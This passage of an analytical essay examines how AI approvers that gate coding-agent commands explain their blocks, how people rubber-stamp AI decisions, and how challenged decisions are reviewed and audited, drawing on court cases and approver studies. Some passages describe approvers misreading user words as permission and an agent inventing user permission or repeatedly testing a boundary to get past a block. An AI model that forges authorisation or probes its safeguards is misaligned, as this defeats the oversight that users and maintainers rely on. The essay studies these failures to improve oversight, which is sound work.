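Operators may also worry that applicants who know every reason will game the system. Whether that is a problem depends on what the applicant changes. If a family brings its assets under the limit, it has done what the rule asks. Hiding savings is fraud, and the remedy is to check the figures rather than keep the limit secret. If renaming a branch were enough to get its deletion approved, the approver would be at fault for relying on the name.

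The worry is more serious for security decisions because, as Arunkumar V acknowledges, giving every reason for denying access tells an attacker more about the policy. For benefits, however, the paper argues that disclosure is better on balance, because an applicant who fixes one of three problems and gets another refusal loses time and money. It recommends that eligibility notices give every reason, or at least mention that more than one applies. A security team that doesn't want to reveal its rules could also use the second option, which warns honest users that one change may not be enough.

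A coding agent may also read the notice and look for a way around the block. Some workarounds are welcome, such as making a backup so that the deletion can be undone. The agent could also invent the user's permission, but this is harder if the approver accepts permission only from the user's own messages, as Anthropic's does.

Companies also often object to full disclosure on the grounds of trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU held that a company can't decide for itself whether that justifies withholding information, but must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

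### Two notices for the blocked deletion

Suppose Rules 1 and 3 both apply to the request to "clean up old branches". A bad notice might read:

> We blocked this command because the branches have no backup and deleting them can't be undone. Irreversible deletions are against team policy.

This is true, and it sounds like useful advice. But a user who makes a backup and tries again will run into the freeze. A better notice would be:

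> We blocked the deletion of two branches on the shared server, old/search-page and old/production-test, and both are still there. Two rules each block this deletion, so you need to deal with both. First, you asked to "clean up old branches" without naming any, and we found no sign of a backup. You can either name both branches in your request or back them up first. Second, the shared server is frozen for a release until the end of 6 December, so you can try again from 7 December. If you meant only the branches on your own machine, you can tell the agent, because these rules don't cover them. If any of this is wrong, you can ask the project's maintainer to review decision 4127.

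The better notice includes at least one fact from each reason and shows which changes are alternatives and which the user must combine. It also distinguishes a fix from a different request, since deleting local branches wouldn't help a user who wanted to delete the shared ones.

The notice could still be wrong, because a language model makes the decision and may react to something outside the rules. If the word "production" is enough to trigger a block, it is a third independent reason that the notice doesn't list. The operator can check for this before sending the notice by applying its advice to a stored copy of the request and running the approver again. One test would name both branches and move the date past the freeze. Another would also move the date, but add a backup instead of the names. As with any flip test, each needs several runs. If the approver still blocks either version,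 the notice is incomplete and the operator should not send it to the user as advice.

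## When a person signs off on an AI's decision

Many refusals go out under a person's name even though an AI made the decision and wrote the reason. For example, a benefits officer signs the letter, or a project's maintainer clicks "confirm". The AI's reason becomes the person's own only if they weighed it before approving the refusal, and people often don't. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command when a coding agent asked for permission to run it.

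### Whose reason it is

Suppose that instead of blocking the branch deletion, the approver sends the request to the maintainer and recommends refusing it because the branches have no backup. One maintainer checks the server, finds no backup and refuses, though she would have allowed the deletion if she had found one. The missing backup is her operative reason, even though the approver wrote it down. Another maintainer refuses because the approver recommended it, and would have clicked "allow" just as quickly if it had recommended that, so his operative reason is the recommendation. To find out what led to his refusal, an investigator would have to test the approver.

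When an approver gives a reason it didn't act on, a person who really adopts that reason can make up for this. If the approver reacted to the word "production" and added the point about the backup afterwards, its explanation was a post-hoc rationalization, but the first maintainer's refusal still rests on the missing backup. This helps only with the cases that reach her. If the approver uses branch names to choose which deletions to send on, she will never see an equally risky deletion of a branch whose name sounds less important.

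An operator could tell the two maintainers apart by reversing the recommendation while keeping the facts the same. People remember cases, so each version would have to go to a different reviewer.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared people with the company's own automated approver. Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The automated approver judged the same commands.

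| | Approver blocked it | Approver allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic gives the number of commands that each side caught, along with the 800 and the 6, and the rest follow by subtraction. Judging by these figures, a second check by a person would have added very little. If either the tester or the approver could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the approver alone. If the tester had had the final say, 800 commands that the approver blocked would have gone ahead. That number is probably too high, since the testers saw an ordinary prompt, and a warning from the approver might have made them look harder.

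Testers also did worse as the prompts accumulated, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The approver's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The artificial setting probably made people look worse. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing terrible could happen in a test environment. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The results also leave out mistaken refusals. An approver that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so the 89% is informative only alongside the low rate of wrong blocks that Anthropic measured on other data.

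Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study in an announcement promoting auto mode. The gap of 75 percentage points is too large for a slightly favorable study design to explain. But the 13.6% is much less reliable as an estimate of how well engineers protect their own systems.

Anthropic's other comparison uses real work instead of an artificial setting. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

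### Why people reject plans but approve commands

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action. When it presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve single actions by reflex.

The low figure doesn't prove this by itself. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user might reject very few. Plans are different because there are many ways to do a job, and a user may reject a plan because they prefer another way or want to change one step. That is a normal part of working with an agent, whereas rejecting a command interrupts work the user has already agreed to.

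But the harmlessness of most commands can't explain the experiment's results, because every tester saw a dangerous one. The prompts themselves must contribute. They may arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work, and reading a shell command takes some expertise. A plan, by contrast, comes at a natural pause and is written in ordinary language, and the user knows better than anyone whether it matches what they wanted.

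Many users have stopped reviewing commands one by one. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had set a rule letting certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. The work is still in these users' names, even though they didn't individually approve the steps that ran without a prompt.

An operator who wants people to weigh reasons should ask for their approval rarely, and while they can change the direction of the work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

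### When the score is the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, limits how far companies in Europe can rely on the claim that their software only advises and a person decides. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

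Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor credit score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The credit agency may then produce the score only under one of the Article's exceptions, such as explicit consent, and with safeguards for the person being scored.

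The CJEU was concerned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal. The agency could say it hadn't made the decision, and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. An official who clicks through an AI's recommendations is in much the same position as the bank, because they answer for the decision but can't explain it.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling rests on a factual finding about what lenders do with the score. A policy document stating that "a human makes the final decision" therefore does little to settle whether the ruling applies. The CJEU stressed that the case involved three parties, so it is less certain that the ruling covers an employee who approves the output of the employer's own system, though the reasoning seems to apply there too.

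However, agreement alone is an imperfect test of whether a reviewer is using their own judgment, because a careful reviewer who checks every file will also follow an excellent system almost every time. The bank's near-automatic refusals show that the score had a decisive effect, but not whether anyone at the bank judged the applications for themselves.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

The Federal Court of Australia dealt with missing human thought in nearly the opposite way in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A taxpayer owed about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer typed some details into a template system, which generated a letter stating that the tax office would accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" an estimated interest charge. The officer didn't read the letter before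 it went out. The taxpayer showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid.

The tax office later said that it had sent the letter in error, and waived only a small part of the interest. The taxpayer argued that the letter had already granted the waiver. Two of the three judges agreed that this was the letter's natural reading but still ruled against him. They held that a decision needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had agreed to a payment date, but he hadn't reached any conclusion about waiving the interest.

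Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, because automated systems increasingly decide matters without human thought. He would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see it as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown whatever it had sent by pointing to a mismatch between the text and what an officer was thinking. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted this.

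In October 2018, Australia's highest court declined to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018). *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article that uses the case as its example, argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision".

The two courts were protecting different things, but the contrast should worry anyone who relies on an automated letter. The person affected in *SCHUFA* gained protection because humans were barely involved in the decision, while the taxpayer in *Pintarich* lost a waiver he had in writing because no human thought had gone into it. *Pintarich* may not extend to an official who clicks "approve" on an AI's recommendation, since even a careless click could involve some conclusion. Some Australian statutes also avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the agency's. Kerr's approach still seems better for automated notices, because the recipient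 can read the letter but can't know what the officer was thinking.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025, the Trump administration canceled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, had used ChatGPT to identify projects related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One project labeled DEI was an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against the government in May 2026 and permanently barred the terminations (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*).

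The government had argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". In passages quoted by the Miami Herald, she found "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE employees had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's rationales made sense, and said the government couldn't escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT".

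The people who lost their grants were never given those rationales. In at least one letter, the endowment's acting chairman said only that the agency was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. A chatbot supplied the labels, DOGE staff used them, and the acting chairman signed a letter with a more general explanation.

The case is good authority for holding an agency responsible for reasons it takes from an AI without checking them, but weaker authority for a duty to think before signing. McMahon held that the cancellations violated constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no power to make them. Officials who read every file and then canceled the same grants for the same viewpoints would presumably have lost too.

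### Do reasons need a human reasoner?

Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, argues that for many public decisions, a responsible person must have thought through the reason, and that having one on file isn't enough. He exempts simple, low-stakes matters, such as a fishing license or a ticket for a driver filmed running a red light. His main example is Nevada's plan to have a Google AI service draft rulings on unemployment benefits. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if they agreed. The state expected this to cut the work from three hours to five minutes.

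One danger is that a mistake becomes hard to correct. A court reviewing a benefits ruling can't replace the referee's judgment with its own, so it may have to defer to findings that no referee really made. Pasquale's deeper objection is that a ruling should reflect engagement with the person it affects. He finds legal support in *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had to consider objections to a development on land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred. The minister relied on a summary, and Justice Susan Kiefel held that this wasn't enough because he was considering "someone else's view" of the objections.

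The best reply is that institutions have long adopted reasons drafted by staff. Law clerks draft opinions for judges, and civil servants write the submissions that ministers sign. Hardly anyone thinks a judgment stops being the judge's because a clerk wrote the first draft. Pasquale reports that the law professor Adam Samaha even defends some rubber-stamping as a way for overloaded officials to get acceptable decisions without using too many resources. In *Tickner* itself, another judge, Justice Burchett, said that a minister may have help finding the facts and arguments, provided the minister then evaluates them.

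Pasquale answers that a clerk has experience of the world and applies legal reasoning to it, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. This is the weaker part of his case, because it doesn't show that a model's draft will be worse than a clerk's, and the signer can check either draft against the file. His legal point is stronger, because if the duty to consider belongs to the official, the drafter's skill doesn't matter.

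The reply shows that authorship is the wrong test, but not that signing is enough. It was tolerable for a minister to sign a civil servant's draft without reading it partly because the civil servant had usually read the file, could answer questions about it and might have argued over it with colleagues. When an official signs an AI's draft without reading it, it may be that no one in the institution has considered the case.

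The signer doesn't have to read everything. Pasquale mentions a case with over 700 pages of submissions and concedes that making a minister read every page would be excessive. He would require decision-makers to consider the core arguments, and would add more of them if there are too many cases for that. Anthropic's experiment shows that human judgment can be much less accurate than the software it is supposed to supervise, so requiring it can lead to more mistakes. For a coding agent's commands, where the aim is to prevent damage, accuracy should probably take priority. A person who loses a benefit has a stronger claim to have someone consider what they said, even if that takes longer.

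### Signs that a person adopted the reason

Asking signers afterwards is a poor way to learn whether they considered the AI's recommendation. People in the choice-blindness experiments fluently defended faces they had rejected, and an official could as easily defend a recommendation they never read. In the United States, courts following *Morgan* rarely allow such questions. Samaha doubts that "thoughtfulness audits" are practical, because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, and even random audits cost money. Ordinary system logs can reduce both the difficulty and the cost.

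An auditor should first check whether the reviewer could see the underlying evidence. If the screen showed only the AI's summary and recommendation, the reviewer couldn't have checked the reason. A maintainer, for example, needs to see whether a backup exists, and a benefits referee needs the transcript. The log should show which documents the reviewer opened. A reviewer may open a document without reading it, but one who never opened the decisive document and had no other way of knowing its contents can't have weighed it.

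The time a person spends on a review is most informative when it is very short. An hour-long hearing produces roughly 9,000 words, which take more than half an hour to read, so nobody can read the whole transcript in a five-minute review. Five minutes might still be enough for a referee who conducted the hearing and remembers it. Long times are much weaker evidence, because people leave windows open while they do other things.

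To interpret a reviewer's rejection rate, an auditor needs to know which recommendations were wrong. Suppose a reviewer rejects 30 of 1,000 recommendations, and a later check finds that 50 of the 1,000 were wrong. If 25 of the rejected recommendations were wrong, the reviewer caught half the errors, but if only one or two were, the reviewer did no better than chance. If nobody knows which recommendations were wrong, the operator can plant a few bad ones, as Anthropic did, and make sure that approving them has no effect. The auditor should also check whether the reviewer catches fewer errors towards the end of a shift.

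Edits that change the substance of the AI's reason are useful evidence that the reviewer checked it. A reviewer who deletes a false claim about ownership, or adds a second obstacle that the AI missed, has compared the draft with the case. Changing "utilize" to "use" shows only that they read the sentence. Some drafts need no changes, so an unedited reason means little in a single case. But 500 in a row would be suspicious, especially if a later check finds mistakes in some of them.

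Once reviewers know which signs of checking count, they will learn to produce them without checking, for instance by opening every file and changing a word. Catching planted errors is the hardest sign to fake, because it requires the checking that the signature is supposed to represent. An operator could also have reviewers write down a provisional verdict and their main reason for it before they see the AI's recommendation. This takes longer, but it records what they thought before the AI could influence them.

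If these signs are missing, the decision record should list the AI as the decision-maker and name the person who released the decision. The operator should then test the AI's stated reason as it would for any other automated decision, because the signature adds no evidence that the reason is genuine.

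## Reviewing a challenged decision

Someone who disputes an AI approver's decision usually wants a different outcome, but a reviewer has to examine the reason first. A bad reason doesn't prove the outcome was wrong. An agency that loses in court because it gave a bad reason may make the same decision again on better grounds. After a challenge, a command may likewise be blocked again or a benefit refused again for a better reason.

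### Five questions in order

| Question | Where the reviewer looks | A failure in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Was the reason on record when the decision took effect? | Times and order in the decision record | The operator wrote the reason after the user complained |
| Did it drive the decision? | The flip test | Naming the branches doesn't lift a block for vagueness |
| Does the policy allow it as a ground? | The policy text in force at the time | The approver blocked the command because of a word in a branch's name |
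| Do the facts support it? | What the approver saw, and what was true | The user had named the branches |
| Would like cases get the same treatment? | Earlier decisions and reruns | The approver allowed the same request from a colleague |

The reviewer first checks when the reason was written, because a reason written after a complaint is poor evidence of what the approver did. The reviewer then applies the flip test, because even a good reason may have had no effect on the decision.

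A reviewer who finds a failure should still finish the list, because the later answers help the reviewer decide what to do about it. If a reason didn't drive the decision but is true and permitted, a new decision may well be the same.

The reviewer needs to check the facts in the stated reason against both what the approver saw and what was true. If the approver was wrong only because it never saw a command's output, the operator needs to let the approver see such output rather than change how it judges.

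The question about like cases is the hardest to answer because any two requests differ somehow, and the reviewer has to find a difference that matters under the policy. *Chenery II Revisited* (Deacon, 2024) argues that agencies inevitably make policy through individual cases, partly because they must give reasons and decide consistently. If an agency refuses one applicant for a stated reason, it has to apply that reason to the next applicant or explain why it doesn't. An AI approver can't follow precedent in this way unless the operator shows it earlier decisions or writes them into the policy.

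Changing the model can also change how the approver treats similar cases. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate the severity of failures in coding sessions, including unwanted deletions, on a scale of 1 to 10. Even with written criteria, some models tended to judge more severely than others. But if the approver wrongly allowed a colleague's deletion on Monday, consistency doesn't entitle anyone to another wrong approval on Tuesday.

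### The right danger and the wrong permission

A reason can be timely, genuine and of a permitted kind and still be inadequate. In most of the dangerous approvals Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but mistook the user's words for permission.

In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main project. The risky action was a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, and the user had said nothing about overwriting history. In another pattern, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the approver treated that as permission for the next.

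Suppose the approver records "the user asked to clean up the PR" as its reason for allowing the force-push. The approver had this reason before the command ran, and it probably drove the decision, since the approver had recognised the danger and needed some ground for allowing it. The policy also lets users authorise risky actions. The only flaw is that the user's request doesn't cover this force-push. A reviewer looking for invented or dishonest reasons would miss that, so it is better to ask which words authorised the action and whether they covered everything it would do.

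Anthropic tried rewording the approver's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good. Sending such a case back to the same approver may produce the same mistake unless the reviewer points out exactly what the user did and didn't authorise. This pattern is probably based on only a handful of cases.

### Using another model as the reviewer

An operator facing thousands of challenges will be tempted to have a second model check the first one's reasons. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Six open-weight models applied written rules to cases about policies, contracts, administrative regulations and basketball transactions, and explained their decisions.

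An AI could correctly reject a claim and give either of two explanations. One is that the claimant missed the deadline, although a valid waiver had excused the delay. The other is that the waiver excused the delay but the policy doesn't cover the claim. Someone who checked only the outcome would accept both. The second is much more useful to the claimant, because arguing about the deadline can't get the claim approved.

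Zhao and colleagues called a justification complete if it included every required judgment, tied each one to the right rule and to evidence, and combined them correctly. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete justifications. The rate ranged from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst.

This standard is stricter than asking whether the reasoning proves the answer. If a claim fails on coverage, an explanation that stops there may prove the answer but still count as incomplete. Some of the 40.2% are therefore reasonable arguments. The study also examined only what the models wrote, so even a complete justification may not have influenced the decision.

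Telling the models to cover every condition reduced the share of incomplete justifications by only about 2 percentage points in free prose and 1.3 in structured fields, and neither change was statistically significant. A similar instruction helped many models a great deal in Arunkumar V's study of refusals. Part of the difference may be that those models only had to explain a decision they were given, while the models here also had to make the decision.

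Models were poor at detecting incomplete justifications. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 existing evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on correct answers with complete and incomplete justifications. The best scored 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56.0% on this task but 70.5% when the set also included wrong answers, so it seems to have been much better at detecting wrong answers than missing reasons. Llama-3.1-70B accepted 98% of the complete justifications but also nearly 90% of the incomplete ones.

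A small model trained specifically for the task reached 69.2%, which is an improvement but still too low for deciding appeals. The labels weren't perfect either, since the combined judgment of three experts matched them on about 87% of responses.

Other evidence suggests that the question a model is asked makes a large difference. In Arunkumar V's study, GPT-6 Luna did very well when asked whether acting on an explanation would work. *AgentJudgeBench*, a test of models that judge agents' use of tools, found that giving the judges a structured list of criteria improved agreement by up to 6.5 points. But without reference answers, accuracy on hard cases levelled off at 77% to 82%, whatever the size of the judging model.

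A second model therefore seems useful for sorting challenges and checking specific points, such as whether the user named the branches. The operator should use the policy to list the required points beforehand, because the evaluators in *RGDT-Bench* had general criteria but no list for the particular case. When the stakes are high, a person with access to both the evidence and the second model's opinion should decide the challenge.

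### The same result on new grounds

After the Securities and Exchange Commission lost the 1943 *Chenery* case, the managers asked again for their shares to convert like everyone else's. The Commission refused again in 1945, this time relying on its own experience and the statute. It explained that managers could influence the share price and the reorganization while buying stock, which could harm investors even if nobody intended it.

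The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. Murphy wrote that the Commission's first error gave the managers "no vested right" to the result they wanted, and that the Commission had been "bound to deal with the problem afresh". Its new ground resembled the one its lawyers had offered too late in 1943, but this time the Commission had examined the problem itself and adopted the ground as its own.

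Deacon recounts that Justice Robert Jackson, in a dissent Frankfurter joined, accused the Commission of "administrative authoritarianism" for refusing the transaction when no regulation forbade it. Murphy answered that an agency can't foresee every problem. An agency may apply a new standard to past conduct if doing so causes less harm than a result that defeats the statute.

An agency that wants to rely on new reasons must make a new decision. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020) concerned DACA, a program that shielded from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended it in 2017 on the Attorney General's advice that it was unlawful. A trial court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to issue a fuller one.

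Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the 2017 decision in place. She wrote a memo that repeated the claim of illegality and added other reasons, such as a preference for judging each case individually. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the department could either elaborate on Duke's reasons or make a new decision with new ones. Nielsen had chosen to elaborate, so she was limited to Duke's reasons. Even her "serious doubts" about the program's legality differed too much from Duke's reason, which was that the program was unlawful rather than legally risky.

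A department that decides again has to take responsibility for the choice and consider what it previously missed. Duke had never considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the work permits and other benefits, or how far people had built their lives around the program. So the government wasn't quite fair in calling the demand for a new decision "an idle and useless formality", and neither was Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed in dissent.

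Courts can't repair a discretionary decision themselves. In *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023), a federal bank regulator had barred a former bank chief from the industry and fined him $125,000. An appeals court found that the regulator had used the wrong test for causation and had blamed him for too much of the bank's losses, but it upheld the penalties because it thought the evidence supported them. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. The regulator had discretion over whether to punish him and how severely, so it had to reconsider the penalties in light of the smaller losses attributable to him.

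### What English courts let officials add

English judges have a more flexible rule for officials who want to add to their reasons. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a family had asked a London council for housing, and the council's decision letter gave a reason concerning harassment at their previous home. The council later admitted that this reason was inaccurate and tried to supplement it with a sworn statement.

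In *Ermakov*, the Court of Appeal allowed later evidence of a decision-maker's reasons only for "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction" (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog, *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons*, 2013). The court saw no justification for saving a decision with evidence that the real reasons were wholly different from the stated ones. It said that if the stated reasons are manifestly flawed, later reasons should save the decision only in very exceptional cases.

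The Court of Appeal restated the approach in a 2021 case about London traffic schemes, available on BAILII. It noted that material produced after a decision can't have played any part in making it. Officials may clarify a reason that lacks detail, but they generally can't supply reasons later if they gave almost none at the time. The court also doubted that the trial judge had needed to go through an official's statements line by line, deleting inadmissible sentences. These remarks aren't binding, because the court decided the case on other issues.

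Landmark Chambers' *Ioannou v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2014) describes how a planning inspector who explains a decision in a later statement may fit the explanation to the gaps the challenger has found. This raises suspicions about what the actual reasons were. An AI approver's operator could do the same far more easily.

### Explaining an old verdict or making a new one

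A language model ordinarily doesn't remember its past decisions, as an official might. If asked why it blocked a deletion last week, it can only read whatever record the operator gives it and write an account that fits. This new account has no better claim to be the original reason than one written by anyone else who read the record.

The new text can still be useful as an argument for the decision. In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish how someone reaches an answer from how they defend it. When four small models stated an answer first and then defended it in a fixed structure, they were right 83.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% when they reasoned first. But the researchers warn that a structured justification may make a wrong answer more convincing. An operator could give the reviewer such a defence, but should never record it as the original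 reason.

A legitimate elaboration should point to something that existed when the approver decided. The operator can quote the stored chain of thought, state the rule a rule number refers to, or explain what a force-push does. If the recorded reason was "no sign of a backup", a later note can list the commands the approver checked, but it can't add that the branches belonged to someone else.

If the original reason can't support the decision, the operator should make a new decision and label it as new. The new decision needs its own number and time, and a record of the facts, policy and model behind it. The person affected should have a chance to respond to any new ground before the new decision becomes final, because their first challenge couldn't have addressed it.

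If a model makes the new decision, the operator should leave the old verdict and its explanation out of the input, since either could steer the result. The operator should also fix the number of runs in advance. Otherwise, someone could rerun the case until the model blocked it again, and keep only that run.

The policy may have changed since the original decision. Today's rules should normally govern a request to delete something tomorrow, but an application for last March's benefit usually depends on the rules for that month. The new decision should state which version it applies, so that nobody can quietly choose the version that supports the old result.

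### When sending a decision back wastes effort

A new decision isn't always worth making. The Supreme Court returned Calcutt's case to the regulator more than eleven years after the investigation began. *Calcutt* recognises a narrow exception to returning a case when there is "not the slightest uncertainty" about the outcome, as when the law required the agency to do what it did.

Since 1946, the Administrative Procedure Act has also required courts to consider whether an error was prejudicial. This harmless-error rule is in tension with *Chenery*. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the FDA had not considered the companies' marketing plans before refusing to authorise their new e-cigarette products. According to SCOTUSblog, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the appeals court had used the wrong standard when it rejected the FDA's claim that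 the omission was harmless.

*Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) explains that a court may not need to send a case back to the agency if the error had no bearing on the agency's procedure or the substance of its decision. But showing that the agency would have reached the same result isn't always enough, and the exact limits remain unclear. A commentator on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, had criticised *Calcutt* and read the 2025 e-cigarette decision as a retreat from it.

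The clearest case for correcting an AI approver's stated reason without asking for a new decision is when a fixed rule leaves no room for judgment. Suppose an approver blocks the upload of a password file to a public website but cites the wrong rule number. If the policy forbids every such upload, the reviewer can correct the number and leave the block in place, since asking for a new decision would only delay the user.

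The reviewer should be more careful when the policy calls for judgment. A rerun may take only seconds, but a benefit applicant could wait weeks for a person to decide again. Getting the same block in five reruns doesn't prove that the approver's first error was harmless. If the word "production" caused the first block, it will probably cause the other five.

Even when a block stands, the person needs the corrected reason.

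### Codex's override as an appeal

OpenAI's documentation describes one way for Codex users to challenge a denial. The user types `/approve` and selects one from a list of up to ten recent denials in the current thread. Codex then records the user's approval for that exact action and for one retry in the same context.

The retry still goes through the reviewer. The reviewer can see that the user has explicitly approved the action, but it still follows its policy and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

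Letting the user override a denial, followed by a second review, is a sensible remedy for a mistaken block that depends on what the user wanted. It quickly replaces a vague earlier instruction with a clear approval of one action. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions, so a tired user who overrides one denial doesn't allow a whole category. The second review also keeps a hurried click from bypassing the policy's firm prohibitions.

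The override, though, works more like a request to reconsider with one new piece of evidence than like an independent appeal. The same kind of reviewer applies the same policy again, so a hidden influence on the first denial may well affect the second. Nobody has to determine whether the original reason was true or whether it caused the denial.

It also serves only the user. A colleague whose branch is at risk can't object before the reviewer approves its deletion, and the list contains only denials, so nobody can use it to challenge a wrong approval. After the deletion, a new decision might come too late anyway. The colleague would need someone to restore the branch, if that is still possible, and to correct whatever led the reviewer to allow the deletion.

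Both companies also set automatic limits on denials that can bring in a person. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Anthropic's system stops the agent after three in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is available. These limits stop an agent from repeatedly trying to get past a boundary, but mistaken denials count toward them just as correct ones do.

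A team could turn the override into a real appeal with little added process. It could send disputed denials to someone who neither requested the action nor runs the approver, give that person the decision record, and let affected colleagues object to approvals as well as denials.

### The challenge to the blocked deletion

Suppose two of the team's rules block the request to "clean up old branches". One applies because the user hasn't named the branches and there is no backup. The other is a release freeze that bars all deletions until the end of 6 December. On 1 December, the approver blocks the request but cites only the first rule. The next day, the user challenges the decision, saying that they meant both shared branches, which are no longer needed.

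The project's maintainer reviews the case. The record shows that the approver gave its reason at the time. To test whether the reason drove the block, she reruns the request several times with the date moved past the freeze, so that the freeze can't hide the effect of anything else:

| Change to the request, apart from the date | Result in five runs |
|---|---|
| None | Blocked five times |
| The user names both branches | Blocked five times |
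| The user names neither, and `old/production-test` becomes `old/checkout-test` | Allowed five times |

The cited reason fails the test. The approver still blocked the request when it named the branches, but allowed a version without the word "production", even though that version was still vague and there was still no backup. The reason is allowed by policy and supported by the facts, but it doesn't explain what the approver did. Earlier records also show unequal treatment, because the approver had allowed equally vague requests for branches with more ordinary names.

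The maintainer can keep the block in place for now without a new decision, because the freeze leaves no discretion. She withdraws the original explanation, tells the user about the freeze in a correction dated 2 December, and reports the fault in the approver to the engineer who runs it.

After the freeze, the request needs a new decision. The maintainer makes it herself on 7 December because nobody has fixed the approver yet. She asks the team about both branches. Nobody needs `old/search-page`, but another engineer says she needs the unfinished work in `old/production-test` for another week.

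The two existing rules would now allow both deletions, because the user has named the branches and the freeze is over. The maintainer allows the first but refuses the second under a new standard that nobody may delete a branch while a colleague is still using it. This resembles the Commission's second *Chenery* order. The user had no warning of the standard, but waiting a week would do little harm, while the deletion would destroy someone else's work. Before making the refusal final, the maintainer tells the user about the new ground and invites a reply, and the user does not object.

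She records the result as a new decision, attaches the team's replies, and adds the standard to the policy so it covers the next request. The user deletes `old/search-page` that afternoon and `old/production-test` a week later, once the other engineer has finished with it.

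## Auditing reasons across many decisions

The maintainer who challenged the blocked deletion found further evidence of the fault in earlier records, where the approver had allowed equally vague requests for branches with more ordinary names. An audit makes such comparisons across hundreds or thousands of decisions. It can reveal patterns that no single case shows, but only if the auditor samples the right decisions and has enough access to test them.

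### Patterns across cases

The easiest pattern to find is a stock phrase. Suppose an approver wrote "this can't be undone" in 180 of 300 denials. Each explanation may look reasonable by itself, but the auditor finds from the records that a backup existed in 100 of the 300 cases. The phrase appears in 58 of those (58%) and 122 of the other 200 (61%). The approver writes it about equally often whether or not it is true, so a reader learns almost nothing about the case from it.

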